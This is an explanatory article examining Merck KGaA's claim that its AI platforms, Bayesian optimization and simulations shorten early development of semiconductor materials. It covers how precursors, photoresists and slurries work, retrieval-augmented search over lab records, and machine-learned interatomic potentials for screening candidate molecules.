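# Merck's claim that AI cuts early development of semiconductor materials from years to months

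## What Merck announced and how a chip material is developed

Semiconductor materials are the chemicals and gases that chip factories use to build circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is later cut into hundreds of chips. Developing a new one takes years. In July 2026 Merck KGaA, a science and technology company in Darmstadt, Germany, claimed that the first part of that work now takes a few months instead of the two to three years that used to be normal. Merck credited three tools. The first is Elvis, its in-house AI platform for materials research. The second plans experiments by Bayesian optimization, a method that uses a statistical model of past results to pick the next test. The third is the digital twin, a computer model of a particular material, process or plant that engineers update with measured data.

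If "a few months" means three to six, the speedup is between fourfold (24 months cut to six) and twelvefold (36 months cut to three). It applies only to the early stage. A material that gets through must still be manufactured at larger scale and pass the chipmaker's own tests before anyone can build a product with it.

Merck began as a pharmacy in 1668 and now has three businesses: life science, healthcare and electronics. In slides for the industry association SEMI, Merck (2024) put the electronics business's 2023 sales at €3.66 billion, a little over a sixth of the group's €20.99 billion. Semiconductors bring in 80% of the electronics business's revenue, or about €2.8 billion, according to a Taiwanese news report from September, *默克高層主管賓·韓下月調派台灣 承諾加碼半導體研發投資* (何, 2026). In the United States and Canada, the business trades as EMD Electronics because Merck and Co., an unrelated drugmaker,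 owns the Merck name there.

### The claim and its source

The claim became public through DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese news outlet that covers the electronics industry. DIGITIMES published the Chinese version, *「AI for AI」成半導體材料新戰略 默克：AI不是取代科學家* (2026), on July 21, 2026. The headline translates roughly as "'AI for AI' becomes the new strategy in semiconductor materials; Merck: AI is not replacing scientists". Kuo (2026) followed two days later with an English account filed from Germany, *Merck makes 'AI for AI' its new semiconductor materials strategy*. Kuo had also published *Merck ramps up AI semiconductor materials push as Level Up nears completion* on July 20 with a Darmstadt dateline, so Merck most likely made the claim in an interview or during a press visit at its headquarters.

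Both versions of the story are behind a paywall, with a free opening. In the English opening, Kuo lists the Elvis platform, a "BaBE Bayesian optimization tool", a digital twin and a company-wide knowledge platform. The Chinese opening adds the knowledge platform's name, Melinda. Neither opening includes the figure of two to three years or any other duration, or names a person at Merck who supplied one. No second account of the figure has surfaced in English, Chinese or Korean. The free text also lacks the details needed to test the figure: how many projects it covers, for which kinds of material, and when the measured period began and ended.

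*Materials Intelligence™ Solutions*, an undated product page on Merck KGaA's website, says process changes take six weeks instead of six months, and quality problems are solved in weeks instead of months or years. In this trade, a process change usually means altering how a supplier makes a material that customers already buy, which is at the opposite end of the sequence from early development. The six-week figure therefore neither supports nor contradicts the July figure.

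"AI for AI" is Merck's name for its strategy of using AI to develop materials for the chips on which AI runs. Before it used this slogan, Merck KGaA suggested in an essay on its website that software running on present-day chips "could help revolutionize the chips of tomorrow". *So arbeitet ein KI-gestütztes Unternehmen in der Praxis* (2026), Merck's paid article on a German engineering site, shows that the company has a commercial interest both in using AI for its own research and production and in selling materials to the industry that makes the computing hardware. The phrase "AI for AI" does not imply that AI does the development alone, and the Chinese headline's line about scientists suggests that it does not.

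The tool DIGITIMES calls "BaBE" is probably BayBE, short for Bayesian Back End, Merck's open-source program for planning experiments. Merck KGaA (2023) announced BayBE in December 2023 and said that it already powered "dozens of use-cases" inside the company. The names differ by one letter and the tools do the same job, but no published source states that they are the same tool. The match is plausible because a job notice from EMD Electronics for a head of materials AI lists Bayesian optimization in a program that spans all the business's research sites, which at least places the method in the relevant part of the company. If BaBE is a separate internal program, the published tests of BayBE would still be evidence about the method, but not about the tool in the claim.

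The term "digital twin" is less clear, because Merck uses it for several things. One of Merck KGaA's electronics pages describes digital twins of synthesis and purification units that let engineers monitor and control production in real time. A twin of a running plant could hardly shorten the search for a molecule that nobody has made yet, so the July claim presumably refers to some other model, perhaps of a material or a deposition process.

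### What the materials have to do

A chip factory builds circuits in layers. For each layer, it lays down a film, prints a pattern on it, removes the unwanted parts and flattens the result. Each step uses its own materials, and their requirements have little in common. Precursors, photoresists and polishing slurries show the range.

A precursor is a chemical that turns to vapor and reacts on the wafer to leave a thin film. Atomic layer deposition is the most demanding way to use one. The factory lets the vapor into a chamber, where its molecules attach to the wafer until no free sites remain on the surface. A purge clears out the leftover vapor. A second gas then reacts with the attached molecules, another purge follows, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle adds roughly a tenth of a nanometer or less, so the factory sets the thickness by counting cycles. The precursor must vaporize at a moderate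 temperature, survive the heated pipe to the chamber, and then react readily on the wafer. The last two requirements can conflict, because a molecule stable enough to survive the pipe may react too slowly on the wafer.

One example is Merck's molybdenum dioxide dichloride, a precursor for molybdenum films. *Merck opens new semiconductor materials facility in Korea* (Nam, 2026) reported the opening in October 2026 of a plant in Eumseong, South Korea, that will produce the precursor for nearby chipmakers. The molybdenum film is a candidate to replace tungsten in the conducting paths inside chips. According to a Korean report on the same plant, *머크 CEO "한국 고객 요구에 신속 대응"⋯음성서 차세대 반도체 소재 생산* (황, 2026), chipmakers want the film to keep resistance low as the paths get narrower, since resistance wastes power and produces heat. They also need it to form evenly inside the narrow, deep structures of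 3D NAND, a kind of flash memory that stacks hundreds of layers.

It is possible to put both requirements into numbers. The resistance of a conducting path is

R = ρL / A

where ρ is the resistivity of the metal, L the length of the path and A its cross-section. Halve the width and the height of the path and A falls to a quarter, so R rises fourfold. In practice it rises by more than that, because electrons in very thin metal collide more often with surfaces and with the boundaries between crystal grains, which pushes up ρ as well. Evenness has a measure of its own, step coverage: the thickness of the film at the bottom of a hole divided by its thickness at the top. Take a hole 100 nanometers wide and 10 micrometers deep (round figures, for illustration). The vapor has to travel a hundred times the width of the hole and still leave the same film at the bottom, so that step coverage stays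 close to 1. A working specification would set limits on resistivity and step coverage, and further limits on impurities, deposition temperature and cost.

Nothing public connects this precursor with the July claim. It is simply a material whose job is easy to state.

A photoresist is a light-sensitive coating that the factory spreads over the wafer and exposes to light through a patterned mask or, in the newest machines, to light reflected from one. The light changes how easily the coating dissolves. A developer liquid then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed part, and what remains shields the film underneath during etching. Chipmakers want a photoresist that prints fine lines with smooth edges and needs little light, because a lower dose lets them process more wafers per hour. But a lower dose also means fewer photons for each feature, which makes the position of a line's edge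 more random, so faster exposure tends to produce rougher edges.

Polishing slurries are liquids that contain fine abrasive particles and reactive chemicals. A machine presses the wafer against a rotating pad, and the slurry between them wears down the high spots until the surface is flat enough for the next layer. A good slurry works fast, leaves no scratches and stops at the material beneath the layer being removed. How well it stops there depends on its selectivity, which is the removal rate of the upper material divided by that of the material beneath. If a slurry removes the upper layer at 200 nanometers a minute and the lower one at 2, its selectivity is 100. Harder or larger particles may speed up polishing but may also scratch the wafer.

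The requirements for all these materials change with each generation of chips. In the July 20 article, Kuo reported Merck's view that the industry is getting close to atomic-scale production as it moves from the 2-nanometer generation toward the 1.4-nanometer one. (These are names, and no part of the chip has to measure exactly 2 or 1.4 nanometers.) When a film is only a few atomic layers thick, an impurity or uneven patch that an earlier chip could tolerate may ruin the device.

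### From specification to production

Companies divide up the work differently, but the nature of the work determines the order of the main steps. Merck has not publicly defined "early-stage", so the last column below gives the most reasonable reading of the term.

| Stage | What happens | Early-stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Supplier and chipmaker work out what the material must do | Starting point |
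| Candidate search | Chemists list molecules or mixtures that might do it and rule out most of them by experience, literature or computer model | Yes |
| Synthesis | A laboratory makes and purifies small amounts of the survivors | Yes |
| Film or formulation tests | Engineers deposit, coat or polish test wafers and measure the result | Yes |
| Scale-up | The supplier moves from laboratory amounts to plant amounts | Probably not |
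| Qualification | The chipmaker runs its own tests before it allows the material into production | No |
| Production | The supplier delivers in volume at constant quality | No |

Suppliers seldom receive a finished specification. Ben Hein, who has run Merck's electronics business since May 2026, told reporters in Taipei that suppliers must work closely with customers from the beginning of process development, 何 reported. Merck is also moving the head of its thin-film business from California to Taiwan to be nearer to customers. A target that two companies are still negotiating can change while chemists are already making samples, which makes it harder to measure how long early development takes. One project manager might count from the first conversation and another from the signed target.

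The candidate search, the synthesis and the film or formulation tests form a loop. A molecule may look good in a simulation but decompose when heated, or it may vaporize well but leave carbon in the film. In either case, the chemists return to the candidate list with what they have learned. In each pass through the loop, called a round, the team chooses a batch of samples, makes them, measures them and learns from the results. Early development ends when a candidate is good enough to offer to a chipmaker for testing.

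"Early-stage" could also be read more narrowly, to mean only the candidate search. Much of that search happens on paper and on computers, so a cut from years to months there would be welcome but not very surprising. Synthesis and film tests need flasks, deposition machines and people, so a cut of that size across all three stages would be a much bigger achievement. The claim's wording, which refers to developing materials, fits the broader reading better but does not exclude the narrow one.

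Merck's claim does not cover the later stages on either reading, and those stages are substantial. Merck's Thorsten vom Stein told SEMI in an interview that moving from laboratory experiments to high-volume manufacturing often increases quantities a hundredfold or a thousandfold. The shape of the reactor alone can alter which impurities end up in the product. Ganesh Panaman, who heads Merck's Intermolecular services in the United States, argues that closing the gap between laboratory and chip factory will take coordination across the whole industry as well as money and facilities. Merck concedes in its paid article that many uses of AI have so far concentrated on early research, while process development and scale-up have often changed less, so the bottleneck moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. The article's example is drug candidates, not chip materials, though the lagging stages it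 lists would apply to both.

### Why the search is slow

Chip materials are hard to develop partly because there are so many options. In its essay, Merck KGaA describes choosing among dozens of elements in many possible three-dimensional structures, and calls the task daunting. Developers must also find the right temperature, pressure and gas flow for the chamber, because the same precursor can produce a good film or a useless one depending on these conditions.

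Engineers at the South Korean memory maker SK hynix also face a huge number of possible combinations in etching, the step that carves away unwanted material. 김정환, a team leader at the company, told 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* that the outcome depends on the type and amount of gas, the temperature and the pressure, and that the etching processes in actual use have five or more steps. If each of those four settings had only five possible values, one step would allow 5⁴ = 625 recipes. Five steps in a row, each with a free choice, would allow 625⁵, or about 95 trillion. No laboratory tries more than a tiny fraction of these. Experienced engineers do well because they can rule out most recipes as obviously bad, but their knowledge is less useful when the material is new. 김 also said that new equipment and new materials arrive with each year's products, so a model of the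 process has less time to become accurate than it would in other industries, and that experiments in the research phase yield little data to train it on.

A material must also meet all its targets at once. If one candidate in five passes each of five tests, and the tests are independent, only one in 3,125 passes them all (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). In practice, some properties improve together, which helps, but others conflict, like the stability and reactivity of a precursor or the speed and smoothness of a resist, and then the odds are worse than this calculation suggests. Developers must also decide how to weigh one property against another before they can tell whether a film with lower resistance but more impurities than the last one is an improvement. When Merck KGaA released BayBE, it singled out optimizing many properties at once as a particular weakness of the traditional approach, which relies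 largely on the experimenter's intuition and experience and so also varies between laboratories.

A large search takes a long time because each round is slow. Someone has to obtain the starting chemicals, run the synthesis, purify the product, wait for a free slot on a deposition machine, measure the films and interpret the results. If a round took four weeks, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, 25 rounds would take 100 weeks, or just under two years. That is near the bottom of the range Merck gives for the old way of working. To finish in 24 weeks, a team would have to succeed in six rounds, complete each round in under a week, or combine fewer rounds with faster ones. Larger batches also help if the equipment can handle many samples in parallel.

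The tools in the July claim affect different parts of this sum. A simulation can rule out a candidate before anyone spends four weeks on it, and Bayesian optimization can reduce the number of rounds. Neither speeds up a chemical reaction or frees up a deposition machine, so shorter rounds would have to come from automation, parallel testing or less time lost between steps.

Some of the lost time comes from difficulty finding information the company already has, rather than from the chemistry. *Advancing Materials Innovation Velocity with AI*, the abstract of a Merck talk for the Taipei trade fair SEMICON Taiwan, attributes slow materials research to "siloed data, manual knowledge retrieval, and low-throughput experimentation". Because of the first two, a chemist may well miss the report on a molecule that failed in another laboratory years ago and spend a round making it again.

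## Searching past experiments and reports with Elvis and Melinda

A development project starts with a search of the company's records to learn which similar molecules colleagues have already tried, how the films turned out and why the work stopped. This search takes up little of the two to three years. If it lasts four weeks and is followed by the 25 four-week rounds of the earlier example, a tool that finished it instantly would save about 4% of the total time. The team can save more time by skipping rounds that would only repeat old work. If there are five such rounds among the 25, finding the old results first saves 20 weeks.

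Elvis and Melinda seem to be Merck's tools for this step, though very little about either is public.

### What Merck has disclosed

No public source that names Elvis and Melinda describes them in more detail than the brief labels in DIGITIMES. Merck does not appear to have published which language model either system runs on, which records it covers or how many people use it.

Other Merck documents describe similar systems without using the names. Surésh Rajaraman, chief technology officer of the electronics business, outlined two in the abstract of the SEMICON Taiwan talk. One is an in-house large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, which Merck uses to search its proprietary reports. The other is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things such as a molecule, a film and a measurement. He also promises "provenance and access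 controls", so users should be able to see which document a fact came from, and only people with permission should be able to see it.

Rajaraman also mentioned a "Materials AI co-scientist". In the job notice *Head of Materials AI*, Merck's EMD Electronics describes a "multi-agent" co-scientist that it says is already deployed. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as running a search or filling in a form, and a multi-agent system divides a job among several agents.

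Elvis is probably this co-scientist. Merck built both in-house for materials research, and one business would have little reason to maintain two such platforms. But no published source links the two, and Elvis could also be the name for a wider set of tools. Melinda's role is less clear because it serves the whole company, whereas Rajaraman was describing the electronics business. Melinda may hold the documents that Elvis queries, but this is a guess.

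Merck and the Technical University of Darmstadt also studied how researchers in the electronics business used an unnamed AI application developed in the company. *From tool to knowledge broker* (2025), a post on Merck's website by Kai Beckmann, who then ran the business, describes the study. The researchers used the tool to recall details of earlier projects, to prepare for conversations with specialists in other fields, and as a practice partner for working out ideas. Beckmann's example is a chemist who needs advice from an application engineer, someone who knows how a material behaves in a customer's factory. The tool rephrases the chemist's plan in the engineer's terms and suggests questions to ask. That could also shorten a project, because this translation used to depend on colleagues who knew both fields and were not always available.

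Wohlschlegel, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) almost certainly describe the same study in *Rethinking Knowledge Brokerage*. They don't name the company, but they list the same three uses among research staff at a large science and technology company. They call their findings preliminary, and their abstract has no figures for accuracy or time saved.

### Turning old experiments into searchable data

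Until recently, much of the electronics business's data was not recorded in a form that a search could use. When its scientists deposit a film, instruments such as ellipsometers, which use reflected light to measure thickness, produce many files. According to *How EMD Electronics Unified Scientific Data for Advanced Analytics* (2025), a case study by Revvity Signals, one of the software suppliers, these files were technically readable but lacked context. For example, a file might contain the number 41.7 without recording which precursor, wafer or chamber settings were used.

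To address this, Merck uses software from a second supplier, Scitara, to collect data from the instruments. The software sends the data both to an electronic notebook, where scientists also record what they did by hand, and to a database. In the database, the team builds an ontology, an agreed scheme of terms and relationships. It might define "purge time" as a setting of a deposition run and "thickness" as a property of the resulting film. Scientists can then plot any quantity against any other, or pass the data to a machine-learning tool.

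According to the supplier's case study, some older instruments still could not export their data in July 2025, and the use of AI agents for prediction was still planned. These limitations are more informative than the case study's praise for the result, which is expected from a supplier.

According to the job notice, the new head must "complete global lab digitization", which means connecting more than 100 instruments to electronic notebooks and migrating 1.7 million past experiments. A person reading one experiment every minute would need about 17 working years to get through them, which is a good reason to search them by machine. It is unclear from the notice how much of the migration Merck had finished. Migration also cannot recover details, such as a temperature, that nobody recorded.

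Karen Madden, chief technology officer of MilliporeSigma, Merck's US life science business, stressed data quality in an interview with Buntz (2026), *MilliporeSigma's CTO on AI retrosynthesis, the Merck KGaA–Siemens deal and the chemistry*. Madden values laboratory automation mainly because it makes data more reproducible, which AI needs. MilliporeSigma has set up a loop in which AI designs an experiment and the laboratory returns both positive and negative results to inform the next one. However, the company built this loop around drug molecules, and Buntz mentions electronics materials only as a possible extension.

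### From a question to a proposed experiment

Merck has not published how its search works. Most tools of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. The invented example below shows the steps.

Before anyone searches, software cuts every report into passages of a few hundred words. A model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The database stores each list with the report's number, date, laboratory and permitted readers.

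Now suppose a chemist needs a metal film that forms at 250 °C and contains less than 1% carbon. The chemist types: "Have we tried compound A at 250 °C, and how much carbon was in the film?" The system sets aside any passages this chemist may not read. It turns the question into an embedding q and compares it with the embedding p of each remaining passage, usually by their cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

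The result is close to 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Many systems also run a keyword search, because embeddings handle exact codes poorly and may be nearly identical for compounds A-117 and A-171.

The system keeps the passages with the best scores. Here there are three:

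- a 2017 report from Germany: film grown at 250 °C with a five-second purge, 4% carbon
- a 2021 notebook entry from California: film grown at 250 °C with a 20-second purge, 1.2% carbon
- a 2019 storage test: compound A starts to decompose after three days at 120 °C

The language model receives the question, the three passages and an instruction to use only those passages and cite each source. According to its answer, Merck has tried the compound twice, a longer purge cut the carbon from 4% to 1.2%, and the supply pipe should stay below 120 °C. An agent then drafts the next experiment, a 40-second purge with the pipe at 100 °C.

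The chemist opens the originals and notices that the two films came from different deposition machines, so the purge may have had nothing to do with the improvement. A better experiment would compare purges of 5, 20 and 40 seconds on one machine, using two extra wafers. The search has still been useful, because within minutes the chemist has learned what two laboratories found years apart and has a sensible experiment to run.

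### Documents, graphs and agents

Plain document search is the easiest system to set up because it works with old reports as they are. It is weak on questions that need a complete list. If a chemist asks for every compound that left more than 1% carbon in a film, it will return the ten or twenty best passages even if the archive has 300 relevant ones.

A knowledge graph suits that question better. It stores "compound A, 250 °C, 4% carbon" as a set of linked facts with a pointer to the 2017 report, and a query searches all such facts. But a person or a language model must first extract the facts from the reports, and any mistake they make becomes an entry that looks as reliable as the rest. Rajaraman's abstract includes both systems, which makes sense because the graph can supply the list and the document search can supply the details.

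Elvis and Melinda need access controls for employees as well as outsiders. A materials supplier may work for rival chipmakers, and an answer that used one customer's specification in another's project would be a serious breach even if it were accurate. One precaution is to run the language model on the company's own servers, as Fraunhofer IPK's *A Smart Helpdesk* describes for a prototype company chatbot. In *Technology Lead, Agentic AI and R&D*, a job notice on the site of Germany's federal employment agency, Merck asks for someone who understands data leakage and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document to get a language model to follow them.

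The same notice contains the fullest public description of the agents. Several research programs are to contribute specialized agents to a single platform with common rules, and the stated aim includes "autonomous experiment design and automated reporting". Merck has not said what each agent does. Google's AI Co-Scientist, a system of the same type, is better documented. It has six specialized agents that generate, debate and rank hypotheses under a supervisor agent, according to the trade magazine R&D World.

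A company called Potato uses its language model more narrowly, to propose ideas and interpret the literature. Conventional software, which always gives the same output for the same input, calculates volumes and plans the laboratory robot's movements. Ryan Kosai, Potato's chief technology officer, told the magazine that getting volumes only 95% correct can invalidate a whole experiment. If a recipe has ten volumes and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The same would apply to the temperatures, pressures and times in a deposition recipe. Merck has not disclosed whether its agents generate such numbers or conventional software calculates them.

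### How the search goes wrong

Missing negative results are probably the most damaging problem, because nothing in the answer looks odd. For example, chemists might try a family of compounds 40 times, succeed four times, and write up all four successes but only six of the 36 failures. The archive would then show four successes in ten attempts, so an accurate summary of it would put the success rate at 40% when the true rate is 10%. The team would find out when new samples kept failing, or when an older colleague remembered the unrecorded failures.

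Some of the missing knowledge was never written down. In *Unlocking Tacit Knowledge in Industrial Production*, Finkel and Wurster note that factory workers gain much of what they know through years of practice, and that companies lose this knowledge when those workers retire. People may also prefer to ask each other. In *Navigating knowledge silos and system distrust in cross-sectoral R&D*, Karamova, Fortin and Nikolaev (2026) studied 17 academic and industry experts and found that they deeply distrusted formal knowledge platforms and relied heavily on personal networks. The sample is small, but such distrust could reinforce itself, since people who distrust a platform have little reason to record their failures in it.

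Inconsistent units cause errors, and the smaller ones are harder to notice. If one laboratory records film thickness in nanometers and another in ångströms, which are ten times smaller, a mix-up produces a tenfold jump that is obvious on a graph. A mix-up in pressure units is harder to see. One torr equals 1.33 millibars, so software that reads torr as millibars makes every pressure 25% too low, which is enough to spoil a comparison between two precursors without looking wrong. Storing the unit with every number and converting the number on entry prevents these errors, which is one good reason to build an ontology.

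A wrong citation names a real report that lacks the figure or concerns a different compound. This error is easier to catch because anyone who opens the report will see it at once, but people may stop opening the reports after fifty correct citations.

A summary can also be false when every citation is correct. In the purge-time example, both carbon figures were accurate, but the conclusion did not follow from them. The model may also write a fluent answer when the archive contains nothing relevant. Readers cannot see either fault in the text. They discover it by comparing the original conditions, or when the next experiment fails and the mistake has already wasted a round of experiments.

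A tester can measure these faults by asking questions with known answers, along with some whose answers are not in the archive, and counting the mistakes. At the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, Spindle, Darling and Olugbodi prepared for such a check in a 2024 project on searching the institute's research reports. They selected and labeled reports on known topics so that they could validate the system's responses. Merck does not appear to have published a comparable test of Elvis, Melinda or the co-scientist.

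### Who uses the co-scientist, and who decides

In a second recruitment notice, EMD Electronics' *Director, AI Enabled Discovery and Digital R&D*, the company says it wants to take the co-scientist "from internal platform toward the primary R&D workflow tool" for designing, documenting and analyzing experiments. This notice and the one for the head of materials AI both mention real users, so the co-scientist was more than a demonstration, but it was not yet the main tool. The notices have no exact date but appear to be from 2026, the year of Merck's claim. If they reflect the situation in July, either the projects behind the claim came from a group of early users, or much of the time saved came from other tools. In the director notice, the company also credits its AI portfolio with "measurable scientific impact" but gives no measurement.

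No user count is public for Elvis or Melinda, but there is one for Merck's general-purpose chatbot, the myGPT Suite. Langdock, which supplies the chatbot's platform, reports that it passed 25,000 users within six months of its launch, with more than 14,000 active each month. For Elvis and Melinda, the number of active users would matter more than the number with access, because scientists do not always use what their company builds for them. R&D World reported that bench scientists at one company refused to use models developed by a computational scientist there because they did not trust the models.

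Merck says AI will not replace its scientists. Beckmann compares AI to a car's navigation system, which suggests routes and warns of traffic jams while the driver decides where to go. Beckmann's reason is that employees must critically assess what the tool delivers. Merck also lists human oversight and careful validation of model results among the needs of an AI-supported company. In the abstract of the talk *Materials Discovery in the Era of Scientific Super Intelligence*, Katherine Hutchinson, who runs the business in metal-containing thin-film materials at EMD Electronics, describes AI as an active collaborator but wants "human insight and accountability at the center of the work".

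Materials experts outside Merck give a more specific reason for keeping scientists in charge of the search. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (roughly, "Will AI that 'finds' new materials replace scientists?"; 詹, 2026) reports their view that a good AI system is currently about as capable in their field as a new doctoral student. It can read the literature, process data and propose plausible plans, but it cannot yet judge which direction is worth trying or which odd result deserves a closer look. This is a stronger argument than accountability, but it could weaken quickly as models improve.

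Merck's plans for autonomous experiment design already make the navigation comparison less apt. A chemist who approves thirty machine-written experiments a day has less time to check the sources behind each one than a chemist who designs two. Merck could show how much its scientists still decide by publishing the share of the co-scientist's proposals that they change or reject.

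## Screening candidates with simulations and digital twins

Before anyone makes a candidate molecule, screening programs can estimate whether it will evaporate, survive heating and react with the wafer. Some programs take milliseconds and others need days on a computing cluster, so it makes sense to run the fast ones first and the slow ones only on the candidates that pass.

Merck does some of this work itself. In the SEMICON Taiwan abstract, Rajaraman lists machine-learned interatomic potentials, a fast kind of atomic simulation, but gives no figures for their speed or accuracy. Most of the published figures below come from South Korea, where university groups have reported similar simulations with funding or co-authors from Samsung and SK hynix.

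### Calculating a reaction from its electrons

A chemical reaction rearranges electrons, so predicting one from first principles means solving the equations of quantum mechanics for all the electrons together. An exact solution has three coordinates for each electron, or 300 for a molecule with 100 electrons, and the work soon becomes impossible. Density functional theory (DFT) uses the electron density instead, which is the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. The energy is then a sum of four terms:

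E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + J[n] + Exc[n]

Here n is the electron density, T is the energy of the electrons' motion, V is the energy of their attraction to the atomic nuclei, and J is the energy of their repulsion from each other. Exc corrects for quantum effects that the other terms leave out. Nobody knows its exact form, so every program uses an approximation, and even a calculation carried out without error can disagree with experiment.

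The program adjusts n until E is as low as possible. Chemists do this for the starting materials, for the products and for points along the path between them. The difference between start and end is the reaction energy. The highest point on the way is the barrier, Ea, which largely determines the speed:

k = A exp(−Ea / kBT)

In this formula, k is the number of reactions per second, A is the number of attempts per second (typically about 10¹³), kB is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 150 °C, a molecule reacts about 12 times a second if the barrier is 1 electronvolt (eV), but only once every 20 seconds if the barrier is 1.2 eV.

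The drawback is computing time, which in most programs grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms takes about eight times as long. *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at a few hundred atoms and a few picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. A pulse of precursor vapor in a real chamber may last a tenth of a second, which is tens of billions of times longer.

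### Faster simulations with learned potentials

A machine-learned interatomic potential skips the electrons. Its input is the position and element of each atom, and its output is the energy. Most potentials add up one contribution per atom, and each contribution depends only on the neighbors within a fixed distance:

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N

Each atom has a limited number of neighbors, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms instead of the cube of that number. The force on each atom is the negative slope of the energy, F = −dE/dx. The program moves all the atoms a tiny step under these forces, recalculates them, and repeats the process perhaps a million times.

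Developers run DFT on thousands of small arrangements of atoms and adjust the potential until its energies and forces match the DFT results. To build a potential for simulating plasma etching, An and colleagues ran DFT on crystals, surfaces with missing atoms, loose gas molecules and random mixtures at half the normal density. Many atoms in the low-density mixtures have too few neighbors, as they do on a surface under bombardment. The team then used the unfinished potential to simulate ions hitting a small slab, recalculated 2,000 snapshots with DFT and added them to the training data. They did this three times.

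They used the finished potential to simulate 4,500 successive ion impacts on a block of silicon oxide 3 nanometers wide and 6 nanometers deep. Judging by its density, the block holds about 3,600 atoms, and the impacts cover at least 9 nanoseconds of simulated time. That is roughly ten times as many atoms as DFT can handle, for thousands of times as long.

Building a potential from scratch takes a lot of work, so many groups now start from a general-purpose one that others have trained on a wide range of materials. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic-Scale Mechanisms of SiO2 Plasma-Enhanced Chemical Vapor Deposition Revealed by Molecular Dynamics*, retrained one on 1,579 extra arrangements of atoms to simulate the growth of a silicon oxide film. Kim, Han and Kang (2026), in *From Surface Reactions to Inhibitor Coverage*, used another without retraining to study inhibitors, molecules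 that stop a film from growing where the chipmaker does not want it. Their main surface had 2,592 atoms, but they checked the reactions with DFT on a 162-atom surface. Assuming cubic scaling, a single DFT calculation on the main surface, which has 16 times as many atoms, would have taken about 4,100 times as much computation (16³).

Learned potentials can also predict the properties of a precursor before it reaches the wafer. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Accurate and Scalable Modeling*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) used them to calculate melting points. The table gives errors for all four studies, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom for energies and electronvolts per ångström for forces.

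| Study | What it simulated | Average error against DFT | Comparison with experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Plasma etching of silicon oxide | 15 meV per atom; force 0.29 | Etching rates follow the measured trend but are too high at low ion energies |
| Kim and colleagues | Plasma deposition of silicon oxide | 1.5 meV per atom; force 0.05 | Composition follows the measured trend after rescaling of the gas ratio |
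| Kim and colleagues | Inhibitors and precursors on silicon oxide | 0.36 eV for reaction energies; 0.14 eV for barriers | 2.23 inhibitor molecules per square nanometer, against 2.2 to 2.3 measured |
| Kang and colleagues | Melting of precursors | 1 meV per atom (best potential) | Melting points off by 0.65% to 7.58% |

A model with a small energy error per atom can still predict other properties poorly. If the melting point percentages refer to absolute temperature, an error of 7.58% at 350 kelvins is 27 degrees, even though the energies were almost perfect. The barrier error of 0.14 eV changes the reaction speed at 150 °C by a factor of 46. A chemist could not use such a prediction to set the length of a vapor pulse, but could still use it to distinguish a barrier of 0.8 eV from one of 1.5 eV, which is often enough for screening.

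The inhibitor study also reproduced a ranking that chemists had already measured. Two of its inhibitors leave the same fragment on the surface, but one is bulkier when it arrives and cannot fit into the last gaps. In the simulation, the bulkier one left about 35% more sites open to titanium tetrachloride, a common precursor. In earlier experiments, it had also blocked film growth far less well. This agreement is encouraging, but the three studies of silicon oxide share a co-author, Seungwu Han of Seoul National University, so they are not independent evidence.

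### Screening a precursor, step by step

Schrödinger, which sells simulation software, gives a worked example for palladium precursors in *Innovation in atomic-level processing with atomistic simulation and machine learning*. Each molecule consists of a palladium atom and two ligands, the groups of atoms attached to the metal. In this example, a library of ten ligands gives 55 molecules, ten with two identical ligands and 45 with two different ones.

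The program first checks whether the mixed molecules can exist. Two molecules of type PdAB can swap ligands to form PdA₂ and PdB₂. If the swap lowers the energy enough, chemists will probably never obtain pure PdAB. This check ruled out 14 candidates and left 41.

The next test is for volatility. Schrödinger uses a statistical model that predicts the temperature at which a molecule reaches a given vapor pressure. The model can process hundreds of molecules a second, with an average error of 9 °C on the molecules it was trained on. The error for new molecules is probably larger.

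The training data also contain errors. Schrödinger's developers collected them from "disparate literature sources", according to the company's *How machine learning enables accurate prediction of precursor volatility*, and such sources can disagree. *Thermogravimetric analysis of commercial tungsten molecular precursors for vapor phase deposition processes* (Currie, McNealy-James and colleagues, 2024) reports a measurement of 59 kilojoules per mole for the heat needed to vaporize tungsten hexacarbonyl, whereas earlier publications gave values between 70 and 79.

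Still, a model may do better than a rule of thumb. Chemists often try to make a precursor more volatile by making it lighter, but the heaviest of the tungsten compounds that Currie and colleagues compared was one of the most volatile. It reached a vapor pressure of 1 torr (about 1/760 of atmospheric pressure) at only 62 °C, probably because its bulky groups keep the molecules from packing tightly.

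The third test is thermal stability. The program calculates how much energy it takes to break each bond between the metal and a ligand. QuantumATK's *ALD Precursor Bond Dissociation Energies*, part of the manual for a rival program, gives the formula:

BDE = E(R•) + E(X•) − E(R–X)

R–X is the whole molecule, and R• and X• are the two fragments after the bond breaks. A molecule decomposes by its easiest route, so only the lowest value matters. Schrödinger also includes a route in which a hydrogen atom moves from the ligand to the metal and the rest of the ligand detaches.

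A precursor's volatility and stability determine the range of temperatures in which it is usable. Laboratories measure this range as the gap between the temperature at which the precursor's vapor pressure reaches 1 torr and the temperature at which it starts to decompose. For the cobalt compound in *A Rare Low‐Spin CoIV Bis(β‐silyldiamide) with High Thermal Stability* (2020), these temperatures are 150 °C and 197 °C, a gap of 47 degrees. A prediction error of 9 degrees would hardly matter for this compound, but if the gap were only 10 degrees, the prediction could not show whether the precursor was usable.

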